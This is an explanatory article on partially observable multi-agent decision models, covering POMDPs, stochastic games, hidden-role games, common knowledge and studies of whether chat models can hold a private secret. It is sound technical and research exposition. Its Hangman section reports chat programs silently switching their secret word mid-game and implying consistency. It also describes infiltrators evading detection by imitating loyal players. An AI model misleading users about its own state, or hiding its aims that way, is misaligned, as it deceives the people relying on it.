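# Partially observable multi-agent systems: hidden state, public state and the safety of interacting agents

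## The basic model: states, actions, transitions and observations

In a partially observable multi-agent system, several decision-makers, called agents, act in a shared world and each perceives only part of it. The agents can be people, machines or programs. Examples include card players who cannot see one another's hands, robots that each carry their own camera, and computers that must share a radio channel without a common timetable. Game theorists, control engineers and computer scientists have modelled these systems mathematically since the middle of the twentieth century, and their models have the same few parts: states of the world, actions, probabilities of moving from one state to another, rewards, and a rule for what each agent perceives.

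Partial observation affects safety because an agent can deliberately avoid a danger only if its own information indicates that danger. In a group, the agent with the evidence may not be the one whose action causes the harm. Proving that a group will avoid an accident, or working out what one member could hide from the rest, requires first specifying exactly what each agent observes and when.

### From a chain of states to a decision process

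A machine that is either working or broken can be modeled as a Markov chain, which consists of a set of states and, for each state, a probability distribution over the next state. In each time step, a working machine breaks with probability 0.1, and a broken machine stays broken. The probability that the machine is still working after n steps is 0.9ⁿ, which drops below one half at the seventh step.

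"Markov" means that, given the present state, the earlier past makes no difference to what happens next. Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how programs learn to act from rewards, notes that a modeller can always meet this condition by adding information to the state. If old machines failed more often than new ones, for example, the state would include the machine's age. A world state is therefore a full description of the situation at one moment, including whatever no agent can see.

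Adding actions and rewards turns the chain into a Markov decision process, or MDP. In each step, an operator now chooses to run or stop the machine. Stopping repairs the machine, which takes one step and leaves it sound at the start of the next. The probability of the next state now depends on the action as well as the present state. The transition distribution T(s′ | s, a) gives the probability of reaching state s′ from state s under action a. The reward function R(s, a) is +1 for running a machine that is sound at the start of the step, −1 for running a broken one, and 0 for stopping. The operator tries to maximize the expected sum of rewards, either over a fixed number of steps (the horizon) or over an endless run in which a discount factor below 1 shrinks later rewards.

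An operator who can see the machine's condition can simply run it while it is sound and stop it as soon as it breaks. This gives an average of ten rewarded steps for each halted one, or a reward of about 0.91 per step. No operator with less information can do better in the long run.

### Hiding the state from the agent

Suppose the operator cannot see the machine and has only a sensor, which reads either alarm or clear after each step and is right with probability 0.8. This is a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. It adds an observation function O(o | s′, a), the probability of perceiving o after action a has led to state s′. The state can be uncertain even when the sensor has no noise. In Murphy's example, an agent in a maze may see a door clearly and still not know where it is, because the same view fits many places, each of which calls for a different move.

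*The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) illustrates its method with a machine-maintenance problem in which the controller observes only the machine's outputs, which depend probabilistically on its internal condition.

The operator can base its decisions only on its own record, which is the sequence of its actions and observations so far, for instance run, alarm, run, clear. This record is its information state. A policy is a rule that maps each information state to an action, or to probabilities of actions. An operator who decides three times, and gets one of two possible readings between decisions, can face seven situations (one at the start, two after the first reading, four after the second). With two actions available in each, there are 2⁷ = 128 deterministic policies. The general formula in *State Uncertainty*,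 a chapter of a textbook that MIT Press published in 2022, gives more than two billion policies for five decisions, which suggests how hard exact planning becomes.

The record grows without limit, so it helps to compress it. A belief is a probability distribution over what the agent cannot see, given its information state. For the operator, it is one number, the probability that the machine is broken. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues (2014), in *Policy Iteration for Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, credit Åström (1965), in *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I*, with showing that in a POMDP the belief is a sufficient statistic for the record. This means an agent can keep only the belief and lose nothing it needs to choose well. Murphy also uses "information state" for the belief, but the two differ, since different records can lead to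 the same belief.

Bayes' rule gives the new belief b′ from the old belief b, the action a and the observation o:

b′(s′) = O(o | s′, a) · Σₛ T(s′ | s, a) b(s) / P(o | b, a)

The sum applies the transition distribution to the old belief, which gives the agent's prediction before it reads its sensor. Multiplying by O then gives more weight to the states that make the actual reading likely. The denominator is the total probability of that reading, and dividing by it makes the new belief sum to 1.

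Let the machine start sound, with the operator aware of it, and let the operator run it for one step. The predicted probability of a breakdown is 0.1. If the sensor then gives an alarm, there are two ways it could have come about. The machine broke and the sensor was right, which has probability 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08, or the machine is sound and the sensor was wrong, which has probability 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18. So

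P(broken | alarm) = 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.18) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 0.31.

Even after an alarm from a sensor that is right four times in five, the machine is more likely to be working than broken, because breakdowns are rare. A clear reading would have lowered the probability that it is broken to 0.02/0.74, a little under 0.03.

Whether 0.31 is high enough to stop depends on how much time is left. Let b be the probability that the machine is broken. With one decision left, running has an expected reward of 1 − 2b and stopping has a reward of 0, so the operator should run whenever b is below 0.5. With two decisions left, stopping now guarantees a working machine for the last step, for a total reward of exactly 1. Running now at 0.31 and then following the next reading has an expected total of only about 0.81. The break-even belief has fallen to about 0.24, so one alarm is enough to justify stopping.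 The expected reward of each plan is a straight line in b, and the best attainable value is the highest of these lines at each b. Smallwood and Sondik proved that this shape, called piecewise linear and convex, holds for every POMDP with a finite number of steps left, and later exact algorithms rely on it.

### Several agents

The machine now has two operators. Each agent has its own sensor, which is right with probability 0.8, and sees only its own reading. At each step, each agent votes to run or stop the machine. The machine runs only if both vote to run; otherwise it is halted and repaired. The payoffs are the same as before and go to the team. In this first version, neither agent sees the other's vote or learns whether the machine halted or what the step's payoff was. Rewards in these models are results of the agents' choices, and the agents need not observe them immediately. In *Rethinking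 Formal Models of Partially Observable Multiagent Decision Making*, Kovařík, Schmid and colleagues (2019) give the example of a thief who steals a wallet and does not look inside it straight away.

The general model for such situations is the partially observable stochastic game, or POSG. "Game" here covers any interaction between agents, friendly or hostile. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues (2004), in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*, define it as a tuple, that is, a list of the objects one must specify. With transitions and observations written separately, the list is

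⟨I, S, b₀, {Aᵢ}, {Ωᵢ}, T, O, {Rᵢ}⟩

and the machine fills it in as follows.

| Entry | What it is | In the machine example |
|---|---|---|
| I | the agents, numbered 1 to n | two agents |
| S | the world states | sound, broken |
| b₀ | the probabilities of the first state | sound with probability 1 |
| Aᵢ | the actions open to agent i | vote run, vote stop |
| Ωᵢ | the observations agent i can receive | alarm, clear |
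| T | the transition distribution, given the state and everyone's actions | two votes to run: a sound machine breaks with probability 0.1, a broken one stays broken; any vote to stop: the next state is sound |
| O | the observation function, given everyone's actions and the new state | each reading fits the new state with probability 0.8, independently given the state |
| Rᵢ | the reward of agent i, given the state and everyone's actions | +1 running sound, −1 running broken, 0 halted, the same for both |

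Adding the second agent changes the form of T and O. T now takes a joint action, made up of one action from every agent, so no agent controls the next state alone. O now gives the probability of a joint observation, made up of one observation for every agent. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues merge T and O into a single function P(s′, o | s, a). For example, if the machine is sound and both agents vote to run it, the probability that it breaks and both sensors give an alarm is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064.

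Because O covers all the agents' observations jointly, a modeller can make them as dependent as needed. In *State Uncertainty*, two caregivers must each decide whether to feed a baby, sing to it or ignore it. Neither can see whether the baby is hungry, and both hear the same crying, so their observations are always identical. The machine's two sensors err independently, but their readings are still somewhat correlated because both depend on the machine's state. Before any reading, the probability that the second sensor gives an alarm after the first step is 0.26. For an agent whose own sensor has just given an alarm, the probability that the other sensor did too is about 0.38.

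Authors also differ on where to put the randomness. Kovařík and colleagues define the observation function as deterministic, so a modeller who wants noisy sensors adds a hidden variable to the world state. For the machine, this variable could be the result of two weighted coin flips, one for each sensor, that determine whether the sensor errs this time. Nothing changes for the agents, but the "state" now includes whether each sensor errs as well as the machine's condition.

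One round of play, in Murphy's account, runs like this:

1. Each agent chooses an action by its own policy, from its own information state. All choose at the same time.
2. Chance draws the next world state from T, given the present state and the joint action.
3. Each agent receives its observation of the new state.
4. Each agent earns its reward, whether or not it can tell how much.
5. Each agent adds its own action and its own observation to its record, which becomes its information state for the next round.

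In the first round of the machine example, both agents might vote "run", and the machine then breaks. The team still earns +1 because the machine was working when the step began. Agent 1 gets an alarm, but agent 2, by bad luck, gets a clear reading. Agent 1's record is now "run, alarm", and its belief in a breakdown is 0.31. Agent 2's record is "run, clear", and its belief is under 0.03. Bernstein, Amato and colleagues identify this lack of a common estimate as a main reason why single-agent methods do not carry over to multi-agent problems.

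Several familiar models are special cases of the POSG. With one agent, it is a POMDP. If every agent observes the state itself, it is a stochastic game, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953. If there are two agents and their rewards always add up to the same constant, they are pure opponents, as in poker. If all agents share one reward function, the model is a decentralised POMDP, or Dec-POMDP. The machine is a Dec-POMDP. Because the agents in a Dec-POMDP want the same thing, anything that goes wrong between them is due to a lack of information. Usually a planner works out a joint policy (one policy per agent) beforehand, and each agent then carries out its own part using only its own observations.

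Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues tested their algorithm on a problem of this sort. Two nodes of a network share a channel that carries one message at a time, and each successful broadcast earns the team a reward of 1. If both nodes send at once, the messages collide. Afterwards, each node gets a noisy signal of whether a message got through. For a four-step version that starts with both message buffers full, the algorithm found a pair of policies with a value of 3.89 out of a possible 4. The nodes don't communicate about whose turn it is, because the policies settle the turns in advance.

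The multi-agent models come from game trees and from the control theory of hidden states, from Åström onwards. A game tree shows every possible sequence of moves as branches and groups the positions that a player cannot tell apart; *State Uncertainty* traces it to a 1953 article by Harold Kuhn. Daniel Bernstein and three co-authors analysed the Dec-POMDP in 2002 and showed how hard it is to solve. In 2004 Hansen, Bernstein and Zilberstein brought the general game into artificial intelligence with an exact algorithm in *Dynamic Programming for Partially Observable Stochastic Games*; the paper by Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues has the same title and method. The tuple has hardly changed since. Liu and Zhang (2023), in *Partially Observable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Information Sharing*, use almost the same list, but include the horizon explicitly and allow probabilities to differ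 from step to step. Kovařík and colleagues make a larger change by splitting each agent's observation into a private and a public part.

### Why an agent cannot treat the others as part of the machine

To reduce the many-agent problem to a one-agent problem, agent 1 needs to know how agent 2 votes. It could then treat agent 2 as part of the environment, including agent 2's votes in the transition distribution and updating its belief by Bayes' rule as before.

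Suppose agent 1 has voted run, seen an alarm, voted run again and seen a second alarm. After the first alarm, the probability that the machine is broken is 0.31 for any partner who votes run at the outset, but later probabilities depend on how the partner votes in the second step. If agent 2 always votes run, the machine ran in the second step, and the predicted probability that it is broken is 0.31 + 0.69 × 0.1, or about 0.38. The second alarm raises this to 0.30/(0.30 + 0.12), or about 0.71.

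If agent 2 instead votes stop whenever its own sensor gives an alarm, agent 1 should hold a different belief given the same record. A broken machine now stays broken only if agent 2's sensor missed the fault, which has probability 0.2. A sound machine breaks only if agent 2 let it run, which has probability 0.8, and it then failed, for a combined probability of 0.08. The predicted probability of a broken machine is 0.31 × 0.2 + 0.69 × 0.08, about 0.12, and the second alarm raises it only to 0.35. Agent 1 has done and seen the same things in both cases, so the earlier figure of 0.71 depended on how agent 2 votes as well as on the machine and the sensor.

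Murphy writes the general relation for games in which everyone sees the state. The transition distribution that agent i faces is an average of the true one over the other agents' actions, weighted by their policies:

Tᵢ(s′ | s, aᵢ) = Σ T(s′ | s, aᵢ, a₋ᵢ) · Πⱼ πⱼ(aⱼ | s)

where a₋ᵢ stands for the actions of all agents except i, the sum runs over these, and the product runs over the others' policies πⱼ. If those policies change, Tᵢ changes with them, even though the world's own T has stayed the same. The formula carries over to the machine because agent 2's vote depends only on its latest reading, and the probabilities of that reading depend only on the state.

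Even when agent 1's belief about the machine is the same, its best action also depends on its partner's policy. Just after the first alarm, the belief is 0.31 and two votes remain. If the partner always votes run, agent 1 faces the same choice as the lone operator: stopping is worth 1 and running about 0.81. If the partner stops at its own alarms, running is worth about 1.18 and stopping only 0.80, because the partner will probably catch a real fault anyway and a vote to stop would usually just lose a step's reward. Agent 1 therefore needs more than the probability that the machine is broken to choose its action. Bernstein, Hansen and colleagues extend the belief to a distribution over pairs of a world state and a plan that the others might be following for the rest of the game.

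The reduction is sound if the others' policies are fixed and agent 1 knows them, provided that the hidden state includes whatever the others remember. Agent 1 then faces a POMDP. For example, if a partner votes stop only after two alarms in a row, agent 1 must also keep track of whether the partner's last reading was an alarm. In practice the policies are often neither fixed nor known. Agents that learn keep changing their policies, so an agent that treats them as background noise is fitting a model to policies that will have changed by the time it acts. Emery-Montemerlo, Gordon and colleagues (2004) concluded in *Approximate Solutions for Partially Observable Stochastic Games with Common Payoffs* that robots on a team cannot simply run single-agent methods side by side, even though they all want the same outcome.

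Agent 1 also cannot always work out the missing policy by reasoning. A capable partner chooses its votes based on what it expects agent 1 to do, which depends on what agent 1 expects of the partner, and so on indefinitely. *State Uncertainty* gives this regress as its reason for avoiding explicit beliefs in most of its treatment of these games. It instead uses policies that map the sequence of observations directly to an action.

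## Hidden state: what one agent has that the others cannot see

Agent 1 in the machine example cannot see the machine's condition, agent 2's sensor reading or agent 2's vote. Writers on multi-agent systems call all of these hidden, as well as an agent's private goal and its memory. A POSG represents each one separately, and they are not all hidden from the same agents.

| What is hidden | From whom | Its place in the POSG | In the machine example |
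|---|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world | every agent | a component of the world state that no observation reveals for certain | whether the machine is broken |
| A private observation | everyone except its recipient | one agent's part of the joint observation that O generates | agent 2's alarm |
| A private goal or role | everyone except its holder and perhaps the holder's allies | a component of the world state that chance draws at the start and T never changes | what agent 2 is paid for |
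| An unseen action | everyone except the actor | one agent's part of the joint action, absent from the others' observations | agent 2's vote |
| An agent's memory | every other agent | the agent's information state | agent 2's record "run, clear" |

An unseen action can still leave evidence. Suppose agent 1 knows that agent 2 votes stop whenever agent 2 gets an alarm. After agent 1's first alarm, the probability that agent 2 will vote stop is 0.38. If agent 1 votes run and then gets a second alarm, the probability that agent 2 had voted stop falls to 0.28, because a halt would have repaired the machine. Other actions are partly visible, such as the private messages in *Hidden-Role Games* (Carminati, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), where everyone sees who wrote to whom but only the recipient can read the text.

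In a POSG, every agent remembers everything it has done and perceived, which game theorists call perfect recall. Kovařík and colleagues point out that game trees can also represent players whom the rules force to forget, but they argue that no real game against people does this. Chat programs can be made to forget, as described below.

### A private goal as part of the world state

In the Bayesian games that John Harsanyi introduced in 1967–68, each player has a type, which is private information the player holds from the start. A type often describes what the player wants. To represent a type in a POSG, the modeller adds it to the world state.

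Suppose agent 2 has one of two goals, with probability 0.5 each. The "team" type shares the team's reward. The "output" type earns +1 whenever the machine runs, whether sound or broken, and 0 for a halt.

- The world state is now a pair (m, g), where m is the machine's condition and g is agent 2's goal. There are four such pairs.
- The machine still starts sound, so b₀ gives probability 0.5 each to (sound, team) and (sound, output).
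- The goal never changes: T((m′, g′) | (m, g), a) equals the old T(m′ | m, a) if g′ = g, and 0 otherwise.
- Agent 2 observes g, and agent 1 does not.
- Agent 2's reward depends on g, while agent 1's stays as it was.

Because the two agents no longer always share a reward, the game is not a Dec-POMDP. If observations arrive only after a transition, agent 2 must vote once before it learns its own goal. Kovařík and colleagues avoid this by starting every game in a state where nobody acts. Chance moves first, and each agent receives an observation before its first decision.

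Agent 1's belief now covers the machine and the goal together, and evidence about one is evidence about the other. The output type always votes run. A halt costs it 1 immediately, and even with a partner that stops at every alarm, the repair wins back at most about 0.68 later. Let the team type vote run at the outset and afterwards vote stop at its own alarms. Agent 1 has voted run twice and seen an alarm each time. Given the first alarm, the second had a probability of about 0.43 if agent 2 is the output type and 0.27 if it is the team type. So

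P(output | two alarms) = 0.43 / (0.43 + 0.27) ≈ 0.61.

Agent 1 now assigns a probability of 0.57 to the machine being broken. If it knew its partner's type, it would assign either 0.35 or 0.71, depending on the type. Agent 1 has also learned something about its partner's goal, even though it hasn't seen any votes.

### Hidden-role games

In party games such as Mafia, where a few secret killers sit among the villagers, each player has a private role that lasts the whole game. Carminati and colleagues give a general definition of these hidden-role games. Chance divides the players into two teams with opposite rewards, and each player privately learns its own team. The members of one team, usually the minority, also learn everyone else's team. Carminati and colleagues distinguish these games from Harsanyi's, where a player's type contains all the private information that player will ever have.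 In a hidden-role game, only the teams are fixed at the start, and players may keep receiving private observations during play.

When the players can see one another's actions, they can update their beliefs about roles directly. Sane, Sivachandran and Paleja (2026), in *Differentiable Belief-based Opponent Shaping*, write the role as a variable z that chance draws once and then leaves alone. An observer who sees a player take action a, given observation o, revises its belief by

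b′(z) = π(a | o, z) b(z) / Σ π(a | o, z′) b(z′)

where the sum runs over all roles z′ and π(a | o, z) is the probability that a player in role z would act this way. An action that every role would take equally often leaves the belief unchanged, so an infiltrator can stay hidden by acting as a loyal player would. The formula also requires the observer to know how each role behaves. Sane and colleagues train one policy network for all agents, with the role as an input, which gives the observer this knowledge. Observers of unfamiliar agents have to estimate it.

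Carminati and colleagues calculated how much hidden roles reduce the majority's chance of winning in Avalon, a board game. In the five-player version, two players belong to the informed minority. The group repeatedly picks members for missions, a minority member on a mission can make it fail, and the majority needs three successes in five rounds. The majority could always win if the teams were public, but with hidden teams its chance of winning under optimal play is 0.30. This figure assumes that players can send private messages and that the minority knows the majority's strategy and plays the best reply to it. There is a game with the same team sizes in which the majority can do no better than guess the teams at the outset. Ten pairs of minority players are possible, so its chance of winning that game is 0.10.

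The optional role of Merlin in Avalon shows how much a private observation can help. Merlin belongs to the majority and sees who the infiltrators are, but the infiltrators win if they correctly name Merlin at the end. Even with this risk, adding Merlin raises the majority's chance of winning from 0.30 to 0.67. The chance drops to 0.41 if one infiltrator is invisible to Merlin and to 0.28 if both are. This last figure is slightly lower than without Merlin, because Merlin then sees no infiltrators but can still be named.

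Private information can be valuable even when it seems irrelevant. Carminati and colleagues describe three players who each get a card, two marked MAX and one marked MIN, and then vote to elect one of themselves. The MAX team wins if the players elect one of its members. The MIN player can claim to hold a MAX card, so the MAX team wins at most two times in three. If one of the MAX cards has an extra mark, the team can always win. Each MAX player truthfully announces which card it holds. Whatever the MIN player claims, at least one of the two MAX cards has a single claimant, who must be a MAX player, so the team can elect that player. The holder of the marked card learns nothing about the teams from the mark, but the mark makes the two MAX cards distinguishable, and the MIN player can claim only one of them.

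### Does a chat model have hidden state?

Hidden roles can also describe language-model agents. *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Hao, Ding and colleagues, 2026) represents each agent's private knowledge as a parameter θᵢ and compares it to a type. This fits a model that receives a secret instruction before the conversation begins, as with the hidden objectives that a later section examines in systems built like real products. It is less clear what θᵢ should be when someone asks a chat model to think of a secret itself.

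A large language model takes text and computes probabilities for what comes next. A chat program calls the model at every turn and gives it the conversation so far. As *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains, the model retains nothing between calls, so anything it needs from an earlier call must appear in the new prompt. The network has internal activations while it runs, but it computes them from the text.

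In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) describe a chat model playing twenty questions. The model agrees to think of an object but does not commit to one. It generates each answer to fit the previous answers, so at any point a set of objects remains possible. If the user asks the model to reveal its object and then regenerates the reply, the model will sometimes name a different object that also fits every answer. Shanahan and colleagues add that this is easy to fix, for example by having the model record an object in an internal monologue that the user cannot see.

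Thinking of an object is an action that other agents cannot see. An agent with perfect recall would keep its choice in its information state. Many models now produce private reasoning before they reply and may pick an object there, but if the chat program deletes that reasoning after each turn, the choice is lost. The model's information state then contains no more than the public transcript.

### The Hangman theorem

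Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues (2026) made this into a theorem in *LLMs Can't Play Hangman*. In Hangman, a host thinks of a word and shows one blank for each letter. The player guesses letters, and the host fills in the blanks where each guessed letter occurs. The theorem has four ingredients.

1. A *public-only chat agent* draws each reply from a distribution that depends only on the transcript and the user's latest message.
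2. In a *private state interactive task*, the agent privately chooses a secret from a set D before play begins. A rule then gives the one correct reply for each secret, transcript and message.
3. An agent has *hidden-state consistency* if there is some fixed secret in D for which all its replies are correct.
4. An agent has *public underdetermination* if, until the rules of the task single out the secret, at least one other member of D also fits the transcript.

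The theorem is that no public-only chat agent can guarantee both consistency and underdetermination. The proof uses a transcript that fits two secrets and a question whose correct answer depends on which one is the secret. For example, suppose the host has shown six blanks, the secret could be "planet" or "jungle", and the player guesses A. If the secret is "planet", the host must put an A in the third blank. If it is "jungle", the host must reply that there is no A. But the transcript is the same in both cases, so the agent has the same distribution over replies, and one distribution cannot give both answers with certainty.

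A program that always uses "planet" as its secret word needs no memory, because its replies depend only on the transcript and a fixed rule. It is therefore a public-only chat agent. It is consistent, since every reply is correct for "planet". It also has public underdetermination, because other six-letter words fit the transcript until the guesses rule them out. The program meets both definitions, which should be impossible under the theorem.

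The proof fails for this program in the case where the secret is "jungle". "Jungle" fits the transcript, but this program never chooses it, so it never has to give the second answer. The proof requires two words that the agent might have chosen, but the definition of underdetermination guarantees only that there are two words an onlooker cannot rule out. Baldelli and colleagues do specify that the agent chooses its secret, which suggests that it could have chosen differently, but neither of the two properties requires this.

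With that requirement added, the argument works. Let W be the word the agent chose. Given the transcript and the latest message, a public-only agent's reply cannot depend on W, because the agent has no other record of it. But if two words are still possible, the correct reply to a question that distinguishes them does depend on W. Hangman always allows such a question, since two different words of the same length differ in at least one position. A public-only agent that never makes a mistake can therefore have only one possible word at each point, determined by the transcript and the agent's policy.

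An agent without a private memory could still compute its word from the user's opening message, and so play a different word in different games. It could also print the word in code, as Shanahan and colleagues suggest. In both cases the word is hidden only from players who don't know the agent's policy. A host with a private memory can hide its word even from a player who knows its policy exactly.

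### The Hangman experiment

Baldelli and colleagues then tested whether real models keep to one secret. Besides Hangman, they used a diagnosis game in which the model plays a patient with a hidden illness and a scripted player asks about symptoms. After four turns, they split the conversation into separate branches. In the first branch, they asked the model to reveal its secret. In each of five others, they asked whether the secret was a particular candidate. All five candidates fitted the conversation so far, and one was the secret revealed in the first branch. The model passed if it confirmed that secret and rejected the other four candidates, but failed if it had already disclosed the secret before the split.

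They ran 50 episodes for each combination of method, game and model. The models were two sizes of GPT-OSS, from OpenAI, and two of Qwen3, from Alibaba, with sizes given in billions of parameters. In the plain condition, the experimenters deleted the model's reasoning after each turn. These are the percentages of episodes that the main types of agent passed:

| Agent | Hangman: GPT-OSS 20 / 120 | Hangman: Qwen3 32 / 235 | Diagnosis: GPT-OSS 20 / 120 | Diagnosis: Qwen3 32 / 235 |
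|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 2 / 12 | 4 / 12 | 2 / 26 | 12 / 14 |
| Keeps all its reasoning | 94 / 82 | 94 / 98 | 66 / 54 | 16 / 82 |
| Decides for itself when to rewrite a private memory | 50 / 72 | 12 / 78 | 46 / 50 | 14 / 26 |
| Fixed workflow that rewrites a private memory every turn | 76 / 98 | 92 / 100 | 70 / 96 | 18 / 56 |

The plain models' Hangman scores are about what guessing would give. A model that answers each branch independently, with the same chance of a yes for every candidate, does best by answering yes a fifth of the time, which gives it a 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or about 8%, chance of passing. Over 50 episodes, scores from 2 to 12% are compatible with that. Plain GPT-OSS 120B's 26% in the diagnosis game is too high for this kind of guessing, but a favourite answer could explain it. When asked to reveal its illness, the model strongly preferred sarcoidosis, an inflammatory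 disease. An agent that always gives the same answer passes the test without any memory, like the program that always plays "planet". GPT-OSS 120B's favourite Hangman word was also "planet", but without a record of its choice it often confirmed other words too.

The type of memory also mattered. Baldelli and colleagues tested four existing systems that store and retrieve material from past conversation, and these scored between 0 and 14% in Hangman. The low scores reflect what the systems stored. Mem0, for example, recorded which letters the player wanted to guess but nothing about the host's word. In the diagnosis game, however, GPT-OSS 120B scored 50% with Mem0 and 26% without it. Baldelli and colleagues' conclusion that such systems do no better than plain models is therefore true for Hangman but too strong for the diagnosis game.

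The successful workflow called the model a second time after each reply to update a short block of private text, which contained the secret in plain words. This usually took fewer than 100 tokens (words or parts of words), about a tenth of what the model needed to keep all its reasoning. The player could not see the text, but whoever ran the program could, as could another agent with access to its memory. Models that had to decide for themselves when to save something did worse in most cases.

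Private memory helped Qwen3-32B little in the diagnosis game, where it scored 12% as a plain model, 16% with all its reasoning kept, and no more than 20% with any of the memory methods. It often named the illness in its public replies. Baldelli and colleagues suspect that training for helpfulness and openness caused this, but they did not test the explanation. To pass, an agent must both remember the secret and avoid revealing it, so a score near zero does not show which of these it failed to do.

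Other failures also varied by model. GPT-OSS 20B tended to deny every candidate, including the secret it had just revealed in the other branch, while GPT-OSS 120B in Hangman tended to confirm several. The timing of the split made little difference when Baldelli and colleagues repeated the test with GPT-OSS 120B in Hangman after two, four, six and eight turns. The plain model passed 8 to 18% of the time and the workflow 96 to 98%. The version that kept its reasoning passed 94 to 100%, above its 82% in the main experiment.

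They also played one short game each with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in November 2025. Gemini displayed a summary of its reasoning, which showed that it chose "galaxy" in the first turn but used "jungle" when the player asked for an A, and so replied that there was none. All three programs continued the game until the player asked whether the word was written down anywhere, and then replied that it was not. This does little harm in a game, but a medical student questioning a simulated patient would have no sign that the illness had changed halfway through.

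No other group appears to have repeated the Hangman experiment as of October 2026. The nearest independent evidence is from *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models* (Huang, Sun and colleagues, 2025), which tested 17 models, most of them from 2024. The researchers told each model to think of a number from 1 to 10 and then, in separate conversations, asked whether it was 1, 2, and so on, 200 times for each number. If a model picks a number and answers truthfully, the ten probabilities of a yes must add up to 1. For most models the total was close to 0, because they nearly always answered no.

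However, a total of 1 does not prove that a model has a number in mind. One version of GPT-4o scored 1.09, but its total rose to 2.18 when the range was 1 to 3 and fell almost to zero when it was 1 to 40. When its output was made less random, the same model answered yes to 7 about 90% of the time and almost never to other numbers, for a total of 0.99. A program that always picks 7 would score exactly 1, so this test has the same gap as the Hangman definitions.

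Huang and colleagues also had models choose an object and answer up to 250 questions comparing it with others, such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 86.5% of games. They attribute this to the model having no lasting hidden choice. But when they named the object for the model at every step and gave it the correct rankings, it still contradicted itself in 72.5% of games, so most of those failures must have another cause.

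In Huang and colleagues' last test, a model had to think of four numbers and mentally shuffle and discard them over several turns. It then had to name the last number left and a number it had set aside earlier, which are always equal if the steps are followed correctly. Without written reasoning, the best model succeeded in 26% of trials. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 succeeded in all 150, which they attribute to its written reasoning. But the model isn't asked about the numbers until the end, so it can invent four at that point and work through all the steps at once. This wouldn't work in Hangman, because each reply commits the host to something about the word before the player's next guess.

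## Public state and common knowledge

Suppose both agents in the machine example vote stop. Either vote alone would halt and repair the machine, so each agent can be certain that the machine is now sound. But neither sees the other's vote, so agent 1 cannot rule out that agent 2 voted run, got an alarm and now suspects a fault.

Suppose a lamp above the machine now lights whenever the machine halts, and both agents can see the lamp and see each other looking at it. If both have just voted stop, the lamp gives them no new information about the machine, but each learns that the other is also certain that it has halted, that the other knows this, and so on.

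The example separates three notions that are easy to confuse:

- *Everyone knows* a fact if each agent knows it.
- A fact is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end.
- A fact is *public* if every agent received it in a way that by itself makes it common knowledge. Kovařík and colleagues give the examples of speaking aloud in a group and placing a card face up.

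Without the lamp, everyone knows that the machine is sound, but this is not common knowledge. With the lamp, it is public.

### What it means to know something

Computer scientists often define knowledge in the runs-and-systems framework, which Halpern and O'Neill (2018), in *Anonymity and Information Hiding in Multiagent Systems*, summarise. At each moment every agent is in a local state, which contains all the information it has access to. A global state (sₑ, s₁, …, sₙ) lists the state of the environment and the local state of each agent. A run r is one complete course of events, with a global state for every time step. A system is a set of runs, and a point (r, m) is time m in run r. The points that agent i cannot tell from the present one are those where its local state is the same:

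Kᵢ(r, m) = {(r′, m′) : r′ᵢ(m′) = rᵢ(m)}

Agent i knows a fact at (r, m) if the fact is true at every point in this set. Since (r, m) always belongs to the set, an agent can know only true facts.

For an agent with perfect recall, the local state is its information state. If agent 1's record is "run, alarm" and there is no lamp, six situations fit it. If agent 2 voted run, the machine may be sound or broken and agent 2's sensor may have given either of two readings, which makes four situations. If agent 2 voted stop, the machine is sound, and the two possible readings make two more. The machine is broken in some of these situations and sound in others, so agent 1 does not know which it is. An agent knows something in this sense only if it is true in every situation that fits the agent's record, so an agent whose belief in a breakdown is 0.99 still does not know that the machine is broken.

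An agent's knowledge also depends on which runs the system contains. If the agents had agreed to vote stop in the first step, and the system contained only runs where they kept to the agreement, each would know the other's vote without seeing it. The framework defines every agent's knowledge using the same set of runs, and this assumes that all the agents know the rules of their situation and know that the others do.

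### From everyone knowing to common knowledge

Let Ep mean that everyone in a group knows p, and E²p that everyone knows that everyone knows p. *Solving Common-Payoff Games with Approximate Policy Iteration* (Sokota, Lockhart and colleagues, 2021) defines common knowledge through a series of levels. The first level contains every p for which Ep holds, the second contains every p for which E²p holds, and so on. Common knowledge is the information that belongs to every level.

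Common knowledge can be tested without checking infinitely many levels one by one. The test starts at the present point and makes a series of moves, each to a point that some agent cannot tell from the current one. The agent can differ from move to move. Eᵏp holds exactly when p is true at every point reachable within k moves, and p is common knowledge exactly when it is true at every point reachable in any finite number of moves.

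In the case with two stop votes and no lamp, a single move leads at most to a point where the other agent voted run. The machine is sound there, because one stop vote was enough. But at that point the agent who voted run cannot rule out that both voted run and the machine broke. A broken machine is therefore two moves away, so Ep holds and E²p does not. When the lamp is lit, no sequence of moves leads to a broken machine, because an agent who sees the lamp can always tell a lit point from a dark one, and the machine is sound at every lit point.

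### The muddy children

In the muddy children puzzle, some children get mud on their foreheads while playing. Each child can see the others' foreheads but not her own. Their father says aloud that at least one of them is muddy, then asks several times whether any of them knows if she is muddy. The children reason perfectly, and each time they answer truthfully and simultaneously.

Suppose two children are both muddy, and let p be the father's statement that at least one of them is muddy. The four possible situations are MM, MC, CM and CC, where the first letter describes child 1, M means muddy and C means clean. Both children know p, because each sees mud on the other. But child 1 does not know that child 2 knows p. She cannot see her own forehead, so she cannot tell MM from CM. In CM, child 2 would see that child 1 is clean and could not tell CM from CC, where p is false.

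If the father only asked his question, both children would answer no in all four situations, and they would learn nothing however often he asked. His statement rules out CC, so in CM child 2 would know that she is the muddy one and would answer yes to the first question. When she answers no, child 1 can rule out CM and knows that she herself is muddy. Child 2 reasons in the same way, and both answer yes to the second question. The father's statement made this reasoning possible even though both children already knew what he told them.

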